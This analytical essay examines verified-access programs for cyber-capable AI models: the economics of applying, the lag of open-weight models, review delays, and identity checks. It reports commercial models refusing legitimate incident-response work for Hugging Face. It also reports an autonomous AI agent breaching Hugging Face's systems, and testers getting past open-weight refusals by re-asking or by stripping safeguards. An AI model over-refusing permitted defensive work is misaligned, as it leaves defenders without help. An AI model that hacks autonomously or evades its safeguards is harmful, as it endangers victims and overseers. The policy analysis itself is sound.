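A person applies for verified access if p × v is greater than c, where p is the chance of approval, v is the value of access and c is the cost of applying. Suppose access is worth $10,000 to both a defender and an attacker, and reviewers approve 90% of defenders and 2% of attackers. Applying is then worth $9,000 to the defender and $200 to the attacker, so a cost of $500 deters only the attacker. Raising the cost to $3,000 would make no difference to this attacker, but it would deter every defender who values access at less than about $3,300. If reviewers approved half of all attackers, the developer would need a cost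 above $5,000 to deter this one. A developer with accurate reviewers can therefore make applying easy.

Very ambitious attackers are still hard to discourage. A 2% chance of gaining $200,000 is worth $4,000, and an attacker who can apply under several names gets several chances. Even in Indonesia, where the stakes were low, some applicants understated what they owned. Officials visited the homes of many applicants who had passed the interview and found that about a third of those households did not qualify. A review based only on applicants' own statements would have approved them.

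The Indonesian program also missed most of the people it was meant to help. About 40% of the very poorest households never applied, and 84% of the poorest 5% did not receive the benefit, many because the asset test wrongly rejected them. Households that received nothing bore 87% of the costs of applying.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found that making disability benefits harder to apply for in the United States made them less well targeted. The Social Security Administration closed 118 field offices, whose staff helped people apply but did not decide who was medically eligible. The researchers compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%, so the share of applicants who succeeded fell by about 7% (0.84 / 0.90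 ≈ 0.93). That share would have risen if the closures had mainly put off people who didn't qualify.

The closures discouraged people with little education and moderately severe conditions the most. The nearest open office was about ten minutes farther away by car, but the extra driving explains only 4% of the lost applications. Crowding at the remaining offices explains 54%, although it added less than five minutes to the average wait and 3.4 days to the processing time. Other costs of switching offices account for the rest. The people who gave up behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour, so modest delays can drive away applicants who have a lot to gain.

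Whether an ordeal selects the right people depends on the kind of burden it imposes. Waiting in line is most burdensome for high earners. Understanding forms and assembling evidence is hardest for people with the least practice, and Deshpande and Li show in an appendix that Nichols and Zeckhauser's own theory predicts worse selection from this kind of burden. An application for verified access is mostly forms and evidence. A water utility with no security staff would struggle with it, while a well-funded attacker could pay someone who is good at paperwork.

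Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. That ratio depends on who the benefits are meant for, and if only the most severely disabled people deserved them, the closures would have done more good than harm. Similarly, a developer that counts only large software vendors as the defenders who matter will see little harm in friction.

Mistaken approvals are also more dangerous in cybersecurity than in benefits programs. An impostor who claims benefits costs the government the payment, but an attacker with a strong model can do far more damage than the access is worth to them, so a developer could reasonably turn away more genuine applicants than a benefits agency should.

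### How open-weight models change the calculation

A better outside option lowers v for everyone. Suppose the consulting firm from the first example earns $50,000 with access and $30,000 with the best open-weight model, which gives the $20,000 difference. The ransomware group makes $1 million with access and $800,000 without. Then someone releases a better open-weight model, and the firm would earn $49,000 using it, while the group would make $980,000.

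Access is now worth $1,000 to the firm and $20,000 to the group, but applying still costs them $1,500 and $30,000, so neither applies. The checks prevent only $20,000 of theft by a dangerous criminal group, and the legitimate firm they drive away loses only $1,000. As open-weight models improve, checks prevent less harm and friction causes less loss, but more and more defenders will leave even if the developer never changes its checks.

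In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute for the restricted capability at some random time. The restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster on average. Commey's baseline uses assumed rather than measured averages of about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders, so defenders would go without for about four and a half months longer. Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything, because open release also helps opportunistic attackers and can't be undone.

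### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. It used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

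The same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) turned off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, so the results are a reasonable guide to what an approved user could gain. A later estimate covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

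| Measured by | Open-weight model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Level with closed models released 4 months earlier |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Level with a closed model released almost 7 months earlier |
| UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 17 steps on average; the leading American models averaged 28.5 |
| UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | Exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | No exploit that could run the attacker's own code; the leading American models averaged 20 |
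| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Where closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, because closed models have improved unevenly. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would match them. Three months later, Kimi K3 was still far behind on exploits. But it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it initial access.

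The closed models have since moved further ahead. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. With their safeguards off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind, by around the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can do this.

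The gap also depends on the task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with the leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test.

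An analyst who investigates break-ins may therefore lose very little by using an open-weight model. A penetration tester who needs working exploits loses more, and so does an attacker. Checks on exploit development prevent the most harm and also hinder defenders the most.

Lower prices make the outside option even more attractive. At advertised prices, one full run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but a user could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

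Defenders may not always be able to use a new open-weight model the day it appears. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. During that time, a defender who lacked approval from an American company would have needed it from a Chinese one.

### Defenders who have switched

Some security professionals have already stopped using commercial models for at least part of their work. According to InternetUA, some teams moved to open models they could run themselves after a cloud service repeatedly refused their requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in July.

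Switching to an open-weight model avoids almost all refusals. CAISI and AISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not stop either model from developing exploits. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI's testers got around this by asking again. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can also remove its safeguards.

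Until recently, autonomous penetration testing required a commercial model, but Happe and colleagues cite research in which small models that run locally achieved competitive results. A team that has built its tools around a local model has less reason to apply for verified access later, even if the checks become easier.

Nobody has shown how many defenders left because of the checks. Happe and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Chinese developers' models accounted for more than 35% of usage there in May, and American companies' models for just over 52%. Those figures cover every kind of use. teiss reported that GLM-5.2 was also gaining users in Silicon Valley because it was cheaper than the American models and nearly as good at coding.

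Others work locally for confidentiality, as Crowdfense partly does. InternetUA notes that an undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and that criminals who learn of it early can attack before a patch exists.

Attackers can also use open-source tools. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security firm Dream had found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Happe and colleagues mention a similar attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance. These cases don't prove that the attackers had stopped using American companies' models, because an open-source agent is the software around a model and can run on a commercial model as well as an open-weight one.

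### What the developer stops seeing

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, ban accounts, improve its filters and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with a copy that runs on someone else's machine. This is an advantage for a defender with secrets to keep, and AISI counts private hosting among the benefits of open-weight models.

The developer also loses information about its own safeguards. Suppose 100 security researchers each send ten requests a day and the filters block 20% of those requests. If the 20 researchers who account for most of the blocks give up and move to a local model, the refusal rate drops sharply, and the developer may think its filters have improved. The developer also has fewer examples of unusual but legitimate work to use in training the filters to recognize it.

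Attackers who leave hosted services are also harder to study, because the abuse reports that Happe and colleagues reviewed depend on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see on their own systems. Schneier on Security predicts that monitoring by the large companies will give an advantage of "a few months at best", since people will share capable local models as they once shared hacking tools.

Until then, an attacker on a monitored service may be less dangerous than one working in private. After the better open-weight model comes out, the ransomware group in the example steals $980,000 without access to the developer's model and $1 million with it. If the developer had more than a 2% chance of noticing the group and stopping the whole operation, the group would steal less on average with access than without it. But the group could switch to the open-weight model as soon as the developer banned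 it, so the developer would also have to do something with a more lasting effect, such as giving evidence to the police or warning the victims.

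## Waiting for approval and the cost of delay

Many defenders first hear about verified access when a model refuses a request. In April 2026, Helton asked Claude Code about configuration options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers record changes to their code. Anthropic's new filters blocked the question, and Claude Code returned an error message with a link to the application form. Helton applied and was approved "a few days after registering".

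Few applicants have published how long they waited, and Helton applied when the program had a single level of access. The best guide to wait times in late 2026 is what the companies tell applicants to expect.

### From the first block to a decision

In a company, the engineer who hits the block usually can't apply. Anthropic accepts one application per organization, from an owner or administrator, so the engineer has to find that person and explain the problem. That person then has to apply from the right account. A company's Claude account and its Claude Console account, which programmers use to build software on the models, count as separate organizations, and approval for one doesn't cover the other.

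Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is currently lengthening Red Team reviews. Specialized Access has no target, and its reviews take even longer because Anthropic conducts them with the US government. In October, the target for all applicants was seven business days, or nine to eleven calendar days. The new targets are much shorter for incident responders and malware analysts and somewhat longer for penetration testers. A request for more information also counts as an answer, so Anthropic can meet a target without making a decision.

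Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider wait about five business days longer for the Mythos models. A company that needs Defense Access to Mythos on Microsoft's cloud can therefore expect to wait about nine days, even if the review finishes on time. If it has a committed contract with Anthropic, it must also fill in a form and accept an offer in the cloud provider's marketplace before Anthropic sets up the model.

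Mistakes can cause long delays because applicants can't edit or withdraw an application once they have sent it. Suppose a testing firm applies for Red Team Access with a link that reviewers can't open. If Anthropic rejects the application after two weeks, the firm waits seven days to reapply and another two weeks for the new review, for a total of 35 days. Anthropic may ask for a working link instead, but the firm can't count on that.

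OpenAI gives no target for how long approval takes. It tells applicants that verification may be quick, but that when they get access depends on the broader review and account setup. This gives little help to a security manager who has to schedule a test for next month.

Reviewers use some of the waiting time to look up certificates and call references, which makes the checks more accurate. The time an application spends in a queue adds no protection. Anthropic could shorten the queue by hiring more reviewers, without approving anyone it would now reject.

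Waiting is also a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. A ransomware group can apply months before it needs the model, but a hospital can't predict when someone will break into its network. Delay does hinder attackers who want to exploit a newly published flaw before victims patch it, and the seven-day rule slows down anyone who submits repeated false applications.

### Approved but still blocked

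After approval, an administrator usually has to switch the access on, and can easily get this wrong. In the Claude Console, the administrator assigns access to a workspace, a section of the account with its own users. The default workspace, where a small team may do all its work, isn't eligible. On an Enterprise plan, the administrator has to set up a custom role because the built-in roles can't include the access. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, someone must accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing for each model in each location.

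The steps also change. In October, customers who used Claude through Microsoft Foundry or Anthropic's own platform on AWS were done once they linked their accounts. By December, they also had to turn on their tier in Anthropic's portal.

Setup can go wrong in even more ways on OpenAI's API, the interface through which a customer's software calls the models. Daybreak doesn't work in an account's default project, and only an owner of the API organization can enable it in another project, so a project owner without that role has to ask someone who has it. Each request must include a setting for the access level, and the correct level depends on the model. For example, a team with Red approval has to request Blue when it uses GPT-6 Sol. If the team leaves the setting out of a request to GPT-6.1 Terra, the request goes through under standard safeguards. Changes can take about 15 minutes to take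 effect, so a test run immediately after setup can fail even when the setup is correct.

Approved users still get some refusals, so a tester can't easily tell whether the access is off or the filter wrongly blocked the request. Sending a harmless request doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI warns that an ordinary answer from Terra doesn't prove that Daybreak is on. Anthropic's Console shows how many workspaces are active. If both companies also included the current access level in every refusal message, the tester would know immediately whether to call the administrator.

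Users can also lose access they already had. After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the individual Blue accounts that the fault had affected. The company apologized and called it "our error", but those users had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Individuals who lose all their sign-in methods and use a recovery key must wait 48 hours to get back into their accounts, presumably to give the real owner time to notice a thief.

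### How much a delay costs

The security team in the earlier example fixes three more serious flaws a month with access than without it, so it would fix about 1.4 fewer during a two-week wait. Its other work would continue because it still has its public tools.

To see how serious that is, compare it with everything the team stands to gain. Let L be the lead time in days and d the delay. If the benefit of access accrues evenly over the lead time, the team loses this share of it:

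d / L

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so 180 days is a reasonable value for L. With a 14-day delay, the team loses 14/180, or about 8%, of the benefit, which is 1.4 of the 18 extra flaws it could have fixed in six months.

The first days may be worth more than the later ones, for example because attackers are gradually finding the same flaws. Suppose the value of a day's access falls at a steady rate k, so that on day t it is proportional to e^(−kt). The share lost is the value of the first d days divided by the value of all L days:

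(1 − e^(−kd)) / (1 − e^(−kL))

If the value halves every 30 days, k is ln 2 / 30, or about 0.023. For a 14-day delay, the numerator is 0.276 and the denominator is 0.984, so the team loses about 28% of the benefit.

The table applies both formulas to the waits described above, with a lead time of 180 days.

| Delay | How it could arise | Loss if the benefit is even | Loss if it halves every 30 days |
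|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Defense Access, on target | 1% | 5% |
| 9 days | Defense Access to Mythos through a cloud provider | 5% | 19% |
| 14 days | Red Team Access, on target | 8% | 28% |
| 21 days | Red Team Access to Mythos through a cloud provider | 12% | 39% |
| 35 days | Red Team Access, rejected once and then approved | 19% | 56% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed 30-day half-life. With a half-life of 90 days, a two-week delay loses 14% of the benefit instead of 28%. The lead time matters much less when the half-life is 30 days. Cutting the lead time from 180 days to 120 then raises the loss only from 28% to about 29%.

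It also matters why the benefit fades. The second formula is right if the value of access falls with the calendar, whatever the team does. But it may fall because the team finds its easiest flaws first and then has to look harder. In that case a team that starts two weeks late still finds the easy flaws, and it misses only the last and least productive two weeks of the lead time. The loss is then

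(e^(−k(L−d)) − e^(−kL)) / (1 − e^(−kL))

which comes to about 0.6% with the same numbers. The easy flaws do stay open for two more weeks, and that could be costly if an attacker finds one of them. A real team is probably somewhere between 0.6% and 28%, and closer to the bottom if it already has more confirmed flaws than its engineers can fix.

The loss is even smaller if one approval covers several models. Anthropic's tiers include new models as they come out, so a member doesn't normally have to wait for each one. If four models bring the same benefit, losing 28% of the benefit from the first means losing 7% of the total.

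A two-day review does very little harm to planned work, and a two-week review is a moderate nuisance. In an emergency, access may be useful for only a few days. Suppose responders have four days to stop an intrusion. A two-day wait uses up half of them. If each day of access is worth half as much as the one before, because responders need to learn early which passwords the intruder has stolen, the same wait loses 80% of the benefit. A two-week review would not finish until after the emergency was over.

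### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), responders then had to read through a log of more than 17,000 attacker events to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

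Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with commercial models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploit payloads, along with traces of the servers that controlled the attack, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* quotes a technical account in which Hugging Face named the models as Claude Opus and Fable. According to that account, the models refused "a large part of that work" because the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same way as launching one.

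The responders switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, never left the company's systems.

The time saved shows how useful an AI model was to the investigation, but not how much time Hugging Face lost to the refusals. Hugging Face compared its analysis using GLM-5.2 with the usual pace of such work, not with how fast it could have worked with Claude if Claude hadn't refused. It didn't report how long the failed attempts took. The delay may have been short, since Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day and had the hardware to run one. A company without that experience could have lost much more time.

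Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to have it vetted and ready before an incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, saying that responders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code "or getting your account flagged" during an incident (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue's business depends on open models, but his point about accounts is fair, because a responder who keeps resubmitting blocked material looks a lot like an attacker testing the filter.

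Hugging Face did not mention an application for verified access in its disclosure, so it is unclear whether it had applied before the attack. OpenAI (2026), whose own test models turned out to have carried out the attack, announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program. Hugging Face was therefore probably not a member when its investigation began. It is also unknown whether Hugging Face had ever applied to Anthropic, whose models refused the work.

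Approval from Anthropic would probably have removed some of the blocks. At the time, the company's approval program covered Opus but not Fable, so an approved team could have continued with Opus. PromptArmor notes that security teams had reported blocks even on models with relaxed safeguards, so Opus might still have refused to process part of the log.

Hugging Face would be more likely to get its requests through under the December 2026 rules. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* describes the blocked tasks as malware analysis and incident response, and Defense Access now covers both, on Mythos models as well as Opus. But Hugging Face would have needed approval in advance. The job took a few hours, so even a two-day review would have been too slow if it had applied when the first request failed.

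### Applying before an emergency

Defenders can avoid this delay by enrolling before an intrusion. Suppose a hospital has a 5% chance each year of an intrusion in which verified access would save it $20,000. Having access ready is worth an average of $1,000 a year, which justifies spending $300 of staff time on an application. If the hospital applies only after an intrusion starts, it spends the same $300 and gets access too late.

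Defenders can only do this if they know the programs exist. OpenAI's program had been running since February and Anthropic's since April. Yet after the Hugging Face attack, Noma Security's chief information security officer, Diana Kelley, said that no leading AI company offered a verified path for legitimate incident responders, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Kelley may have meant a path that works in the middle of an incident, which would be a reasonable complaint. If not, a security executive at a technology company didn't know about either program, and a hospital's IT manager is less likely to have heard of them.

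Enrolled defenders also have to keep their access working. From 15 December, Anthropic's Defense Access will no longer accept API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a model), and a Console workspace that doesn't meet the requirements stays inactive. A team that set everything up in October and forgot about it could discover the change during an intrusion. Running a sample of old attack logs through the model every month or so would reveal the problem earlier and show which parts of the work the filters still block.

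Many organizations hire an outside firm to investigate break-ins, and that firm then needs the access. Anthropic must first approve the firm for its own work, and approval for client work takes about another week. A firm that has neither approval when a client calls will have to work without the access, but once it has both, it can help many clients, including small ones that would never apply themselves.

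Even a well-prepared team may want a second model. Rob T. Lee wrote for SANS, a security training organization, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee also co-wrote a review of the Hugging Face attack for security executives, which recommends testing an open-weight model in advance. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia agrees about preparing a local model but advises against using only local ones. Commercial models are usually the best available, and many investigations can switch between the two as needed. DeGrazia teaches a SANS course on local models and so has a reason to recommend them, but this advice also supports using commercial models.

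A developer could also offer a faster review to organizations under attack, though Anthropic's instructions don't mention one. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face within five days of the public disclosure, but the two companies were already working together on the incident, so OpenAI hardly needed to verify Hugging Face's identity. A reviewer would know much less about an unfamiliar applicant. Attackers often claim to be in a hurry because people check less carefully under pressure, so a fast track for emergencies would attract false claims. Enrolling before an attack gives the reviewer time to check and lets the defender start work immediately when one occurs.

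For planned work, Anthropic already reduces the loss from a long review by giving organizations that apply for Red Team or Specialized Access a lower tier while they wait, if they qualify for it. Suppose a company's security team gets 60% of its benefit from work that Defense Access covers and 40% from exploit development. If Defense Access arrives after two days and Red Team Access after 14, the team loses about 4% of the benefit instead of 8% when the benefit is spread evenly over time, and 14% instead of 28% when it halves every 30 days.

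This adds little risk, because the applicant has to qualify for the lower tier anyway. How much it helps depends on the work. A company that is breached during its Red Team review can use Defense Access to investigate. A firm that writes exploits for a living gains almost nothing, because Defense Access blocks most of that work. Individuals don't benefit, because they can apply only for the lowest tier.

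## Identity checks and the defenders who give up

Employees of an approved company can get access through its administrator, but independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters have to prove their identity to the AI developer, usually with a passport or another government ID. Some of them decide not to go through this check, and others try but don't pass it.

### What individuals must supply

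Anthropic asks individuals for a government-issued photo ID and a description of their security work. Applicants photograph the ID and may also have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the identity check usually takes less than five minutes. Anthropic requires a physical ID and does not accept mobile driver's licenses or employee badges.

A company called Persona carries out the check and keeps the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep them and can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. It promises not to copy them to its own systems or train models on them.

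OpenAI also uses Persona, but OpenAI asks individuals for three other things first:

- a paid ChatGPT plan
- Advanced Account Security, a setting that turns off the account's password and requires stronger ways of signing in
- a certified hardware security key, a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone

Applicants can't start the identity check until they have all three, so they may spend money on an application that then fails. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Russian citizen who was born in Estonia and has always lived there describes paying for a $100 plan and a €94 key. Persona's system then repeatedly failed to verify photos of their Estonian residence permit. The error message, "Couldn't verify photos", could mean that the system doesn't accept such permits at all, which would make anyone with no other ID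 ineligible, or that the photos were bad, which would be friction.

The key must be a model with current certification under FIDO2, a standard for signing in without a password. It must store its credential so that nobody can copy it to another device, and it must send OpenAI signed information about its model. Two keys made by TrustKey don't qualify. A passkey (a credential that replaces a password) on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify either, but it can serve as the second sign-in method that OpenAI requires.

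Some people can't turn on Advanced Account Security because their employer manages the account or has claimed its email domain. One such user, who had been in OpenAI's program since mid-April with a work account, posted in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. Support suggested a personal email address, so the user opened a new account and completed Persona's check, but OpenAI rejected the application. A poster in another thread had heard that OpenAI automatically rejects new accounts; if so, Support's suggestion could not have worked.

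### What each step protects against

The identity check connects the account to a real person, and the key protects that account at each sign-in, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains. Without the identity check, an attacker banned by OpenAI could easily return under another name. The key is needed as well because an attacker could otherwise steal the account of a defender who had passed the checks.

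Verified accounts are attractive to steal because the model refuses fewer of their requests. The ransomware group in the earlier example spent $30,000 on a front company, and it would probably rather buy a stolen login. Yubico (2026) describes criminals who create, test and resell compromised accounts. Yubico, which sells security keys, gives no figures for this trade, so its description doesn't show how many verified defenders would otherwise lose their accounts.

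A fake sign-in page can capture a password and pass it to a thief, who can then use it. A hardware security key works only on the website where its owner registered it, so a fake page gets nothing useful from it. Passkeys on phones work the same way, but many of them sync through a cloud account, and a thief who breaks into that account may be able to copy them, whereas a thief has to take a security key to use it.

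Advanced Account Security also turns off account recovery by email and text message, since a thief who controls a defender's email could otherwise reset the login. But OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* warns that users who lose every sign-in method and all their recovery keys may lose the account permanently, because Support can't restore it.

Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that if users need the hardware key only when they sign in, an attacker can still steal a session that is already open. OpenAI shortens sessions, which gives the attacker less time. Forrester suggests software passkeys that stay on one device, combined with continuous checks on how someone is using the account, as a more convenient alternative.

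Identity checks have become easier to fool. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, describe AI tools that can produce a selfie of a nonexistent person holding a fabricated document. Companies have responded with stricter tests of whether a live person is in front of the camera. Some honest applicants also find these tests harder to pass.

OpenAI moved its deadline for these security steps twice. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) said that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would need the setting from 1 June. A software passkey was enough at that point. By July, OpenAI had decided to require a hardware key and set a deadline of 1 September. Yubico announced that day that the requirement had taken effect, but OpenAI's later instructions give existing users until 1 October. The extra months helped people who still needed a key,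 but someone who had prepared early with two software passkeys still had to buy a hardware key.

### Four ways to end up without access

An eligible defender can end up without access in four ways. These are easy to confuse, partly because the developer sees something different in each.

| Outcome | What happens | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Never applying | The defender decides against it or hasn't heard of the program | Nothing, or some blocked requests |
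| Abandonment | The defender starts an application and doesn't finish it | An incomplete application |
| Wrongful rejection | The defender finishes, and the developer turns them down by mistake | A rejection that looks like any other |
| Later loss | The defender gets access and then loses it | An account that no longer qualifies |

A simpler form might reduce abandonment, but it would not help people whom the developer wrongly rejects. Better explanations of the privacy rules could persuade more people to apply, but those rejected by mistake would have submitted a passport without getting access.

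OpenAI's forum has several reports of what look like wrongful rejections. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company says Anthropic approved them instantly, while OpenAI kept turning them down even though Persona's identity check appeared to succeed. A coworker on the same team got into OpenAI's program after a few tries on different devices. The researcher suspected the cause was an earlier application they had mistakenly submitted for an organization.

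Another user kept a log of the data passing between their browser and OpenAI. Before the identity check, OpenAI's system listed both the person and their plan as eligible. Afterward, it still listed both as eligible but marked the verification as failed. The user noted that this didn't prove a mistake, since the log didn't include Persona's final decision. They asked OpenAI to compare its record with Persona's and were repeatedly told that OpenAI doesn't overturn results.

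OpenAI may have rejected some of these users for good reasons that they didn't know about or didn't mention. The rejection of the researcher whom Anthropic approved is harder to explain this way, but the two companies may apply different standards.

OpenAI's support staff can't override a denial or explain which check led to it. In August, OpenAI also ruled out retries and appeals. It now lets applicants try again if the website offers another attempt. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed an appeal form in July. Anthropic's current instructions recommend a new application instead. People who can't complete the ID check can ask Anthropic to investigate.

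Keeping the reasons for a rejection secret makes it harder for impostors to learn which part of their story failed. But telling applicants that a photo is unreadable would give impostors almost no useful information, and honest applicants could take a better one. In its standard message, OpenAI says that either it couldn't verify the applicant's identity or the account is ineligible, so the applicant doesn't know whether to find another document, change plans or give up.

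The ambiguity also affects any count of the four outcomes. Several people reported that the page asked them to retry after each failure, so they never got a final denial. If they stop trying, a developer could record that they abandoned the check, even though its system had rejected every attempt.

### The Daybreak Blue verification error

On 19 August, Daybreak Blue users began reporting that their access had disappeared. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user says they had passed verification on 11 August, and another says they had used the access for one day. The page where they had applied now showed the option to start verification, as if they had not done so before.

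An OpenAI representative wrote that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would get an email explaining how to verify again. For some, the link in the email led to an error. Others completed the check but were rejected. One user failed three times and then could no longer start the process.

*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) is a first-hand account by a user who lost access after more than a month in the program. Support confirmed that a technical issue had caused the loss and told the user to reapply. The user followed every instruction, but the new application failed, and Support said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result.

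OpenAI hasn't explained what went wrong in its verification process. It said it had corrected the issue and removed access from the affected accounts, so the process may have approved people without properly checking them. If so, some people who lost access may never have qualified. OpenAI also judged the new applications by its current requirements, so a user could have legitimately qualified in July and failed in August.

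OpenAI could have left the affected accounts active for a week or two while their owners verified again. This would have carried some risk if the fault had let attackers in, but OpenAI could have monitored those accounts more closely meanwhile. Suddenly losing access in the middle of an investigation can be worse for a defender than never having had it, because they have built their work around the tool.

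Defenders can also lose access for more ordinary reasons. The thread about the possible bug began with a user whom OpenAI had removed in July because their paid plan had lapsed. They resubscribed, as OpenAI's email suggested, and submitted the same identity documents, but this time verification failed.

### Why security researchers may object

Many security researchers work under a pseudonym. Anthropic advises applicants to make sure the name on their evidence matches the person it is verifying. Someone who has published for years under a handle can either reveal who is behind it or leave out their best evidence.

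Some defenders have practical reasons for keeping their names private. In February 2026, a researcher known as Celeste, or vmfunc, published findings about Persona that included employee names found in its code. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, reported that some of those employees then received violent threats, and Celeste removed the names. In *the watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026), Celeste mentions also receiving threats daily.

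The findings also gave researchers a reason to distrust the company that checks their IDs. Celeste and two colleagues found 2,456 files of Persona's source code on a publicly accessible server intended for government customers. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that, according to the files, Persona compared faces with watchlists and screened people against lists of politically exposed persons, such as officials and their relatives. Independent specialists told DL News that the research appeared credible.

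The incident exposed code, and Persona says no personal data leaked. In a correction to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), the company said the files came from a testing environment separate from its live systems, and that no customer used all 269 possible checks. Song called the exposure an oversight and said Persona had not yet done an in-depth security review of the project. Celeste credited the company with fixing the problem within hours.

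Even a security researcher who accepts all of this could worry about giving Persona a passport. Researchers know that attackers look for companies that hold many identity documents, and people can't change their face after a leak the way they can change a password. Anthropic's limits on how Persona may use the images reduce the chance of misuse but can't rule out a break-in.

Researchers who expect legal threats from companies may also be reluctant to use an account that links every exploit they test to their legal name. Celeste thanked Song for "not leading with lawyers" and said this already put him ahead of most companies whose code ends up in the news. Anthropic will hand over identity data when the law requires it. Investigators need such records to trace criminals, but a company could also seek them in a dispute with a researcher who acted in good faith. Neither Celeste nor the forum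 users report that this has happened to them.

It is unclear whether security researchers object to ID checks more than other people do. *We need to talk about org verification*, an open letter on OpenAI's forum, protests ID checks for ordinary developers who wanted the o3 model and new image tools. But many security researchers seem willing to show their IDs. The people in the forum threads had submitted theirs, sometimes several times, and were angry that OpenAI still denied them access.

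### A developer who didn't apply

The engineer behind the blog techtipsy, whose coding session Anthropic's safeguards stopped in November, read the requirements of Anthropic's program and decided not to apply. The engineer objected to waiting several business days, giving up exemptions from data retention and handing over a passport, all without any guarantee of approval. They also asked why using an AI model should require an application when anyone can buy a kitchen knife without one.

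The engineer turned to open-weight models on European servers, including GLM 5.3, and used them to confirm the suspected flaw, help fix it and check the fix. The engineer lost time and goodwill because of the refusals, but the product ended up secure. Someone less able to find and use another model might have left the flaw in place.

The engineer's objections about delay and data retention were weaker than the others, because Anthropic's two-day target is short and some organizations can keep an exemption from data retention. The engineer was right that approval isn't guaranteed and that they controlled the product, though the filter couldn't verify that control.

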